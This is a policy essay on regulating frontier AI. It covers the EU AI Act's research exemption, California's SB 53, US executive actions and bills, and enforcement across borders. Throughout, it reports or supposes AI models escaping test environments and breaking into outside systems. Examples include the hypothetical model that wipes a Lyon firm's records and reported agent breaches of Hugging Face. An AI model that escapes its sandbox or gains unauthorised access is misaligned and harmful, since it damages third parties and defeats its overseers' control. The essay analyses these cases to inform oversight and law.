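A system's intended use is a poor guide to its security risk because attackers can put the system to other uses. A company might run a chatbot in Amazon's AgentCore service only to answer customers, but an attacker who hijacked it could take over the company's other agents. The definition also relies on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertisements and technical documents, so the provider can influence how its system is classified.

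A rule could instead depend on an agent's permissions, such as whether it can both read strangers' messages and move money. This would match the risk better but be awkward to administer, because an agent's connections to other services change so often that the rule might cover it one month and not the next. The European Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

### What the research exemption covers

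Two paragraphs of *Article 2*, which sets the Act's scope, deal with research:

- Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that somebody develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This work must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

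These exemptions make sense for a university group with an experimental program. But the leading developers also test their most capable models before release, sometimes with safeguards off, and their staff may use a model for months before the public can. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. The Act has no explicit rule on internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the Act covers most internal deployment but calls the question open.

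Suppose a developer in San Francisco is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The model escapes its test environment and wipes the order records of a furniture company in Lyon.

### The case for covering internal deployment

The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Pistillo's argument from this definition probably works if the developer's engineers in Dublin already write code with the new model. It fails if only the testers in San Francisco have run the model, because they are outside the EU and a hacking test is hardly the model's intended purpose.

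Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market" that includes a company's use of a system in its own business. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they give use in internal processes as an example. But Pistillo doubts that it fits the natural meaning of the words, and this broad reading would not cover the Lyon case unless somebody in the EU had access to the model.

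The Act also applies to deployers (professional users) in the EU, so the developer would be a deployer if the Dublin office ran the test. Covering the developer this way would achieve little, because the duties to assess systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents fall on the model's provider.

The remaining argument is the only one of Pistillo's four that could work without a European office. The Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output "is used in the Union". Pistillo is thinking of research results that a developer shares with its European staff. A lawyer for the furniture company could argue that the model's commands were also output, and that they took effect on a server in France. This stretches the word "used", since the commands harmed the furniture company, which didn't use them.

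Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it only shows that the Act covers the AI system, but the duties that matter most here apply to the model. Pistillo connects the two through recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as being on the market. An agent fits this description well, because a model needs a harness and tools before it can do much programming or hacking.

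Under recital 97, however, the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for the developer's products probably wouldn't qualify for this exception. One used only in tests might qualify, at least until it reached Lyon. The furniture company's records presumably include customers' names and addresses, so their loss could affect people's rights.

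### The case against

The developer's lawyers would probably start with the wording of Article 2. It covers AI systems that a company puts on the market or into service, but general-purpose models only if they go on the market. On this reading, the Act doesn't apply to an unreleased model, no matter how its developer uses it.

Pistillo's reply relies on recital 97 and on an odd result of the lawyers' reading, under which the Act would cover a developer's weaker internal systems but exempt those that use its strongest models. That result is a good reason to doubt the reading. However, a recital can help to interpret a law but cannot override it. In the Lyon case, the wording favours the developer unless the model was already running in one of its internal systems.

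The exemption for science in Article 2(6) is a weaker defence. It applies only if the developer built the model and put it into service solely for research, so a general-purpose model that the developer hopes to sell does not qualify. To separate science from product development, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which treats work as scientific research if it uses small quantities under controlled conditions. By analogy, the exemption would cover training a model to behave badly in a laboratory in order to study the behaviour, but not training meant to improve the next product.

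Pistillo acknowledges problems with this analogy. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is plainly scientific research, and discoveries about today's models often end up in tomorrow's products. But the analogy wouldn't help the developer in the Lyon case, because a model loose on the internet is not under controlled conditions.

The developer's best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts activities like a hacking test before release. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends once the developer starts using the model internally, but the developer in the Lyon case may not have done so yet. If so, the outcome would depend on the sentence about real-world conditions.

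The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The developer in San Francisco meant to run a simulation, so on a literal reading the model's escape doesn't make the test a real-world one. Yet a model that deletes a real company's records has acted outside the laboratory. If judges considered where the model acted, rather than where the developer meant it to act, poor isolation could bring a test under the Act, which would give developers another reason to isolate their tests properly.

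### The dispute over the breaches of 2026

The Commission has another argument, which does not depend on internal deployment. Its guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and the duty to assess and reduce its risks lasts through development and use. If the model that attacked the furniture company were a further-trained version of one already on sale, the developer's duties would cover it. They might also cover it if the developer released it later, but that conflicts with the exemption for testing before release. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

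This uncertainty affects the real breaches too. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The Commission's AI Office has nevertheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Its requests to developers cover, among other topics, whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. The requests show that the AI Office wants to use its powers, but they don't settle whether the Act covers the tests.

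*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It also notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. The case for coverage rests partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, which played a small part in the attack alongside an unreleased model. If the unreleased model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same damage, but OpenAI would have had a stronger case for exemption.

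Anthropic's incidents raise the same problem. In the Commission's view, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems would be the same model that Anthropic later released. The internal research model that scanned about 9,000 targets is a harder case. If it came from a separate training run and Anthropic never releases it, the Commission would probably need one of Pistillo's arguments to cover it.

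The Commission can't simply read the exemption as narrowly as possible, because it also protects ordinary researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers outside the exemptions must follow the same rules as Meta, Google or Anthropic, even if they work in the United States. The compute threshold makes this less of a problem, since few universities could afford a training run of 10^25 operations.

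However, a generous exemption is easy to abuse. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, describes several possible ways around the law, including running a system offshore, feeding live data into a supposed simulation, and splitting a model across systems. An AI developer might also claim that a model is still in testing while hundreds of the company's employees use it every day.

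### How California draws the line

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model with 200 billion parameters would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under California's law. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would need over 1.1 trillion parameters to exceed California's threshold.

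Duties under SB 53 also depend on a company's revenue. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents, but further duties apply only to those with annual revenue over $500 million. Affiliated companies' revenue counts toward that total, so a large developer can't avoid the further duties by moving its model to a small subsidiary. But an independent start-up with billions in investment and few customers would avoid them.

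California deals with internal deployment much more clearly than the EU does. As Pistillo notes, SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. If the developer in San Francisco has enough revenue, it must have a plan for such risks before it releases the model.

It probably wouldn't have to report the attack on Lyon, though. A furniture company's lost orders fall far short of the harm in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and whether the clause on models that deceive their developer applies would be as open to argument as it was for the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena report that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, as New York's RAISE Act does, so a developer would face the same uncertainty in all three states. The EU's rules clearly cover this type of incident, but they may not cover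 the model, which California's law clearly does.

Arnold and Llerena argue that California's standard is far too high for a report that needs little more than a date and a short summary. It also requires the government to know too much in advance, because investigators often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer until they have the details a report is supposed to provide. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was harmed, and keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. They would also let regulators adjust the list as they learn which incidents matter.

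The EU could take a similar approach to its research exemption. Experiments could stay exempt as long as they affect nobody outside the laboratory, but a developer would have to report any test in which a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system. A university studying small models on an isolated computer would have nothing to report, while the developer in San Francisco would have to report the attack on Lyon even if it never planned to sell the model.

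## Writing rules that keep up with the technology

A legal definition that fits today's AI systems may not fit the ones in use when the law takes effect. In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant described this as a pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the rules for it. *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Tekla Emborg, Verfassungsblog, 2023) applies the idea to the EU and says governments can remedy the problem by making rules faster or by slowing the technology down. American politicians and the heads of AI companies are now arguing about both remedies.

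### From proposal to enforcement

The AI Act took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, without rules for general-purpose models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes such rules |
| 2024 | The EU adopts the Act |
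| August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them against providers |

The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt with systems built for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants, which was a reasonable approach at the time. But ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, then reached 100 million users in two months, and negotiators were still arguing over how to regulate the most capable models in the last weeks of the talks.

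The EU was a little faster than the dates suggest, because developers knew roughly what was coming and had to comply from August 2025. But the Commission couldn't penalise developers that ignored the duties until August 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three weeks before it gained that power.

Technical standards take years too. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and standards are supposed to turn this into something a company can build and an inspector can check. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties due in August 2026 by up to 16 months, largely because the standards weren't ready, and the EU has since postponed some of those duties. The experts also began this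 work before agents were in common use, so even standards delivered on time might have been of little use to a company with an email assistant.

The United States could write rules faster and still fall behind the technology. Three members of Congress published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.

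In the 18 months before the draft came out, Anthropic released at least seven versions of its Opus model, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released at least seven numbered versions of GPT, from GPT-5 to GPT-6. That is about one every 11 weeks from each company. Some were small updates, so the count is a poor measure of how much the models improved. But frequent releases are a problem for any rule that names a model or specifies a fixed test, because a test result no longer holds once the model or the attacker changes.

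Some of the delay is hard to avoid. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and respond to public comments before the final rule takes effect, and it would need to hire people who can test these models. The draft partly allows for this delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

### Five kinds of rule

Lawmakers have five main instruments, and none of them is both quick to change and easy to inspect:

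| Instrument | How fast it can change | What an inspector can check | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | In years, or months if an agency can amend them | Whether the company did a specific thing | Companies that want certainty |
| General duties, with codes and standards | In about a year for a code, several for a standard | Whether the company followed the code or its own published plan | Companies that help to write the code |
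| Approval before release | With each decision | The model itself | Companies that can afford to wait |
| Liability after harm | With each court case | Usually nothing until somebody sues | Victims who can identify the developer |
| Voluntary agreements | In days or weeks | Whatever the company agrees to show | Companies hoping to avoid a law |

Detailed rules are the easiest to enforce, but they go out of date the fastest, as the 2021 proposal did. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by letting another body change the details. The Commission can amend parts of the AI Act, including the computing threshold for systemic risk, through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Emborg acknowledges that this gives elected representatives less say, though they can take the power back.

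In 2021, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix every flaw in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by the listed deadline. CISA can add flaws without changing the rule, and an inspector can still check whether an agency installed a particular patch on time. This works because investigators can usually establish that attackers have used a flaw, but it would be much harder to agree on a list of dangerous AI abilities.

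General duties last longer. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice describes how. Experts drafted the code in about ten months, much faster than the standards bodies have worked. Some American states have taken a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three, California, New York and Illinois, with laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers must review their frameworks every year and publish changes within 30 days.

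A company can therefore respond to a new kind of attack within weeks. But the company also sets the standard it has to meet. If its framework promises "suitable isolation" for hacking tests, an inspector has very little to measure. A company can also refuse to sign a voluntary code, as Meta did with the EU's.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators considered a duty of care for AI companies. Such a duty can apply to technology that Congress did not foresee, but companies may not know what it requires until a court rules.

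Approval before release lets officials test the actual model before customers get it, whether or not the developer would have volunteered it. Its speed depends on the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for such checks, warns that they bind only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep pace with releases. The average workload is easy to estimate:

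models under review = releases per day × days per review

The institute counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released seven models in 18 months, the agency would be testing about two models at a time with a 30-day review, or about six with a 90-day review. That workload seems manageable for a well-funded agency, but a 90-day review would take longer than the average gap of 78 days between one company's releases, so the agency would still be testing one model when the company released the next. The estimate leaves out repeat tests after a developer changes its safeguards.

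A check at release would miss some of the worst cases. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so OpenAI would not yet have needed approval for it.

Liability handles unforeseen mistakes better, since a court can ask whether a developer was careless even if no rule covers the mistake. But it has had little success in legislation. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with liability provisions, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes the blueprint it reviewed for treating liability as a single principle, without a standard that a court could apply.

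Even a good standard wouldn't help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only after OpenAI found the connection. An organisation that suffers little damage, such as the Australian agency whose Medicare portal OpenAI's model entered, would also have little to claim. Liability probably works best alongside a duty to keep records and notify victims.

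Voluntary agreements are the quickest to make and to abandon. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) fears that licensing would become a political tool, and points instead to the voluntary testing before release that has taken place in the United States since 2024. But if the company that most needs checking won't sign, an agreement does little about it.

A sensible law might combine these instruments by setting the duty and the penalties in the statute, leaving the thresholds and tests to an agency, and making each test lapse after a year unless the agency renews it. Developers would then know what they had to achieve, and an obsolete test wouldn't stay in force just because nobody had replaced it.

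### How voluntary became compulsory

President Trump tried the voluntary approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

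The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order nonetheless created what a licensing system would need most, a government benchmark that can detect when a model becomes dangerous. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't easily train a model to pass it, but outsiders also can't tell whether it works well or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

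Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. At the government's request, it first offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

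In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. He concedes that no single step does so, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor, so a government request was hard to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) came to much the same conclusion in June, saying that the order was in effect an involuntary system of preapproval.

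Conner's description seems fair, except that a normal licence has published conditions. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public doesn't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

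The legal basis is doubtful too. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this rule fits chatbots badly, because their future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials rescinded in May 2025.

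Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider preference for executive discretion over ordinary rules. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", while another suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic for their dispute over military uses of Claude. The public evidence doesn't show whether that suspicion is right, which is a good argument for publishing the reasons for such orders. Even some companies that had welcomed the promise of light regulation miss having rules, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports some nostalgia for Biden's approach.

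The administration acted within days on a danger that the EU's institutions would have needed months to discuss. Models with Mythos's hacking capabilities were new, and nobody had a tested procedure for releasing them. But if officials can withdraw a product used by the public in an afternoon, its maker should be able to learn the conditions for restoring it and to challenge the decision in court.

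The administration has continued to act without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Three bills in December

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

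| Bill | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Undergo evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards |

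The FRONTIER Act, the oldest, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared. That is very fast for Congress, but four months later Trahan was revising it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that builds its own successors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

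Supporters like the bill because it doesn't write the tests into law. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a press release on Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and that the government should rely on competing verifiers who answer for real outcomes. Verifiers could update their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. But if a developer chooses and pays its verifier, the verifiers may compete to be lenient. The regulator could prevent this by assigning a verifier to each developer.

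The MONITOR Act would turn something like the present informal system into law. The change would matter because a statute can set deadlines, require reasons and give a refused company somewhere to appeal. But like any check at release, the Act would not by itself cover internal deployment.

The SAFE AI draft does cover it, because evaluators would test a model before its developer uses it internally as well as before release. The developer would also be liable for unintended actions its model takes against others, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim. CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing, could limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. This limit would be a version of Emborg's second remedy, slowing the technology, that an agency could adjust. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills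 but call 18 months "a very, very long wait".

None of the three would override stronger state laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would be a floor and "not a ceiling". The Great American AI Act would have overridden many state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it harmful overall.

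If a federal law overrides state laws and then becomes outdated, everybody has to wait for Congress to fix it. California passed SB 53 in 2025 and by November 2026 was already considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs. The drawback of letting states regulate is that a developer may have to follow several sets of rules, and companies have a legitimate complaint if those rules conflict.

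### Who benefits from strict rules

Several heads of AI companies now ask for binding rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, a developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

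David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry gets a regulator, or the rules, to serve its own interests. The worry is reasonable because compliance costs a small company as much as a large one. In a hypothetical case where testing and outside evaluators cost $30 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.3% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 60%. An established company might willingly accept the expense if it kept a smaller competitor out of the market.

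Lawmakers can exempt small companies. The Great American AI Act exempted developers with revenue of up to $50 million. Like California's revenue test, this exemption means the rules don't cover small companies with powerful models.

The capture argument is weaker against Amodei's particular plan, because evaluators inside the labs and a power to block training would burden Anthropic and its nearest competitors most. Sacks advises an administration that already influences releases informally and would lose some discretion under a law. Both men have interests in the outcome, but those interests are not evidence of whether the tests would work.

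Safety advocates have the opposite complaint about Anthropic. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

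*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. After the backlash, Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

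A high bar for blocking a model has merit because officials who must prove an imminent danger in court can't easily punish a company they dislike. Anthropic had suffered in June from the lack of such a bar. But the bar was probably too high for the incidents that have happened so far. The Hugging Face breach came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, and a government lawyer would have struggled to prove that the next breach would. A lower bar for a short suspension, with a court hearing within days, would let officials act before a catastrophe and still protect the company.

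Sacks and the safety advocates are therefore worried about different kinds of regulatory capture. Sacks worries about rules so expensive that only the largest companies can afford to comply, while the advocates worry about rules so weak that their main effect is to block stronger rules. A legislator can check for both by asking who is exempt, who picks and pays the evaluators, and which existing laws the bill would cancel.

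### Evidence that only the companies have

A regulator also needs to know what the technology can do now, and companies hold most of that information. Under the June order, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model counts as a covered frontier model. If the developer doesn't ask, officials may not know there is a model to test.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an outsider can learn with better access. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A regulator who relied on that report would have planned for slower progress than was actually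 occurring.

Readers of the assessment can't check its most important claims, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, and a regulator worried about the pace of AI might well agree. But a company would give the same reason if the evidence were merely embarrassing, and outside readers can't tell which is true here.

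Evaluators with a legal right to enter the labs, as in the SAFE AI draft, could read the evidence without making it public. They would still depend on the company's staff to explain unfamiliar systems, and some would probably hope to work there. The government could reduce both problems by paying evaluators well, rotating them between companies and letting them run their own tests on the models. It should also publish their conclusions and methods, so that people outside the companies also know whether a rule still fits the technology.

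## Enforcing rules across borders

The SAFE AI draft proposes that Congress put government evaluators inside American AI labs. American law would give those evaluators their right of entry, but other governments couldn't send their own, even though the labs' models can do damage in any country. To enforce a rule against a foreign company, a regulator has to claim jurisdiction (legal authority over the case), obtain evidence, order a remedy and collect a penalty if the company refuses to comply, and a case can fail at any of these steps.

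### The Commission's case so far

The European Commission is working through these steps with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

Claiming jurisdiction over foreign companies has a precedent in competition law. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* describes how American and European competition authorities used to pursue only cartels formed on their own territory. As trade grew, they switched to an "effects-based approach", under which a country can prosecute a price-fixing deal made anywhere if it raises prices at home. The AI Act similarly covers foreign companies that supply models in the EU.

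The most obvious effect of a break-in is on the victim. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A European victim would strengthen the Commission's claim to the case, though the companies could still invoke the Act's research exemption.

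Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin reports. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

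A formal request gives the Commission more power than a voluntary exchange. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, without first proving that the company managed a risk badly. But most of the logs and transcripts are presumably in the United States, where Commission staff can't search an office, so they depend heavily on what the companies choose to look for and send.

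The United States has a stronger tool for obtaining evidence held abroad. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. Under this law, a US-based company that receives a warrant or subpoena must hand over the requested data wherever it is stored. The law gives the US government wide reach because so many of the largest cloud and AI companies are American. A similar European law that applied to companies headquartered in Europe would cover fewer of them.

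On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or delay the decision until January. The Commission had not announced any by 6 December, when Stanciuc's article appeared. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Opening a formal investigation would not mean the Commission had found a violation.

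The companies' lawyers could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct before 2 August 2026, when it gained its enforcement powers. The known break-ins happened before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case against a company that left a weakness unrepaired after that date or gave a misleading answer to an October request.

### What the penalties are worth

If the Commission does find a violation, Article 93 of the Act allows it to demand that a company comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also demand that the company restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is the company's turnover, that is:

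maximum fine = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million, or about 11 days' sales. A company in a close race might risk such a fine rather than delay a model by a month.

The Commission also has to collect the fine. American courts generally don't enforce other governments' fines, so in practice the Commission relies on the company having subsidiaries, bank accounts or customers in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell there, which makes them much easier to fine than a developer that gives its model away.

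Restricting market access can cost a company more than a fine. If a company with €20 billion in turnover earned a fifth of it in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it €4 billion in sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine. But European businesses would also lose access to the company's AI model, and some of them use it to find flaws in their own software.

Companies can also threaten to leave a market before regulators restrict them. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta decided not to release their latest models in Europe, citing its "unpredictable" regulation. The European Commission's threat to restrict market access is therefore most credible when the restriction is narrow, such as suspending one model until its developer fixes a particular fault.

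### One hospital and four governments

The Commission at least knows whom it is dealing with. Suppose instead that a developer in one country publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking. A criminal gang in another country downloads it, runs it on servers rented in a third, and uses it to lock the patient records of a hospital in a fourth. Each government can do something:

| Government | What it can do | What limits it |
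|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Order the developer to take down the files, fine it if the release broke a law, and require tests before its next release | The release may have been legal, and other people already have copies |
| The server company's | Order the company to preserve its logs, identify its customer and shut down the servers | It may learn of the attack too late, and the gang may have used a false name |
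| The gang's | Arrest the members and seize their money | It may not know who they are, or may not want to help |
| The hospital's | Investigate, charge the gang, and set security rules for hospitals | Its police have no powers in the other three countries |

The hospital's country has the clearest claim to jurisdiction because the harm happened there, but most of the evidence is elsewhere. Its police would first have to trace the attack to the server company and then ask that company's government for help. Such formal requests often take months, whereas attackers using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours. The police should therefore ask immediately for the logs to be preserved and settle the question of access later. If the server company is based in the United States, American investigators could demand the data under the CLOUD Act even if the servers are abroad.

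Shutting down the servers would stop that gang only until it rented others. Arresting its members would work better, but this depends on their home government, which may have the least interest in helping because the gang doesn't attack anyone there.

The hospital's government might also take action against the developer. If the hospital is in the EU and the model counts as having systemic risk, the AI Act's safety and security duties apply even though the model is free. But a developer with no European sales has few assets there to seize. It could also argue, perhaps correctly, that the gang would otherwise have used another model.

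The hospital's government has by far the most control over the hospital. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a British bill that would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. An inspector can visit the hospital, and good backups would help against any gang, whichever model it used, even if it may seem unfair to threaten the victim with a fine when the gang goes free.

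### Why nobody can recall the weights

When a carmaker recalls a car, it usually knows who bought it, and the owner has a good reason to bring it in. A company that runs its own AI model has even more control, because it can change the model overnight or close a customer's account, as Anthropic did in 2025 with accounts used by spies.

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, they can run it on their own computer without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off and may not know who has it. The developer can release a safer version or revoke the licence, but criminals can ignore both.

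Model weights are also easy to copy. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) says that this can be done in seconds. The largest models take longer, but not long enough to make copying difficult. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

Taking the original files down does little once other people have copies, as the spread of ARTEX after it disappeared from GitHub showed.

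Popular models spread even more widely. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a report on a July press conference, gives an official figure of over 10 billion worldwide downloads for Chinese models. This exceeds the world's population, so it must include many repeated and automatic downloads. But if even one download in 10,000 left a lasting copy, there would be a million copies. A recall that removed 99.9% of them would leave a thousand, probably held by the people least willing to cooperate, and each could be copied again.

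A government that wants to stop a dangerous ability from spreading therefore has to act before the weights are published. This is a good reason to test the most capable open-weight models before release, but a weaker reason to ban them, because defenders use them too, as Hugging Face's staff did after the July break-in.

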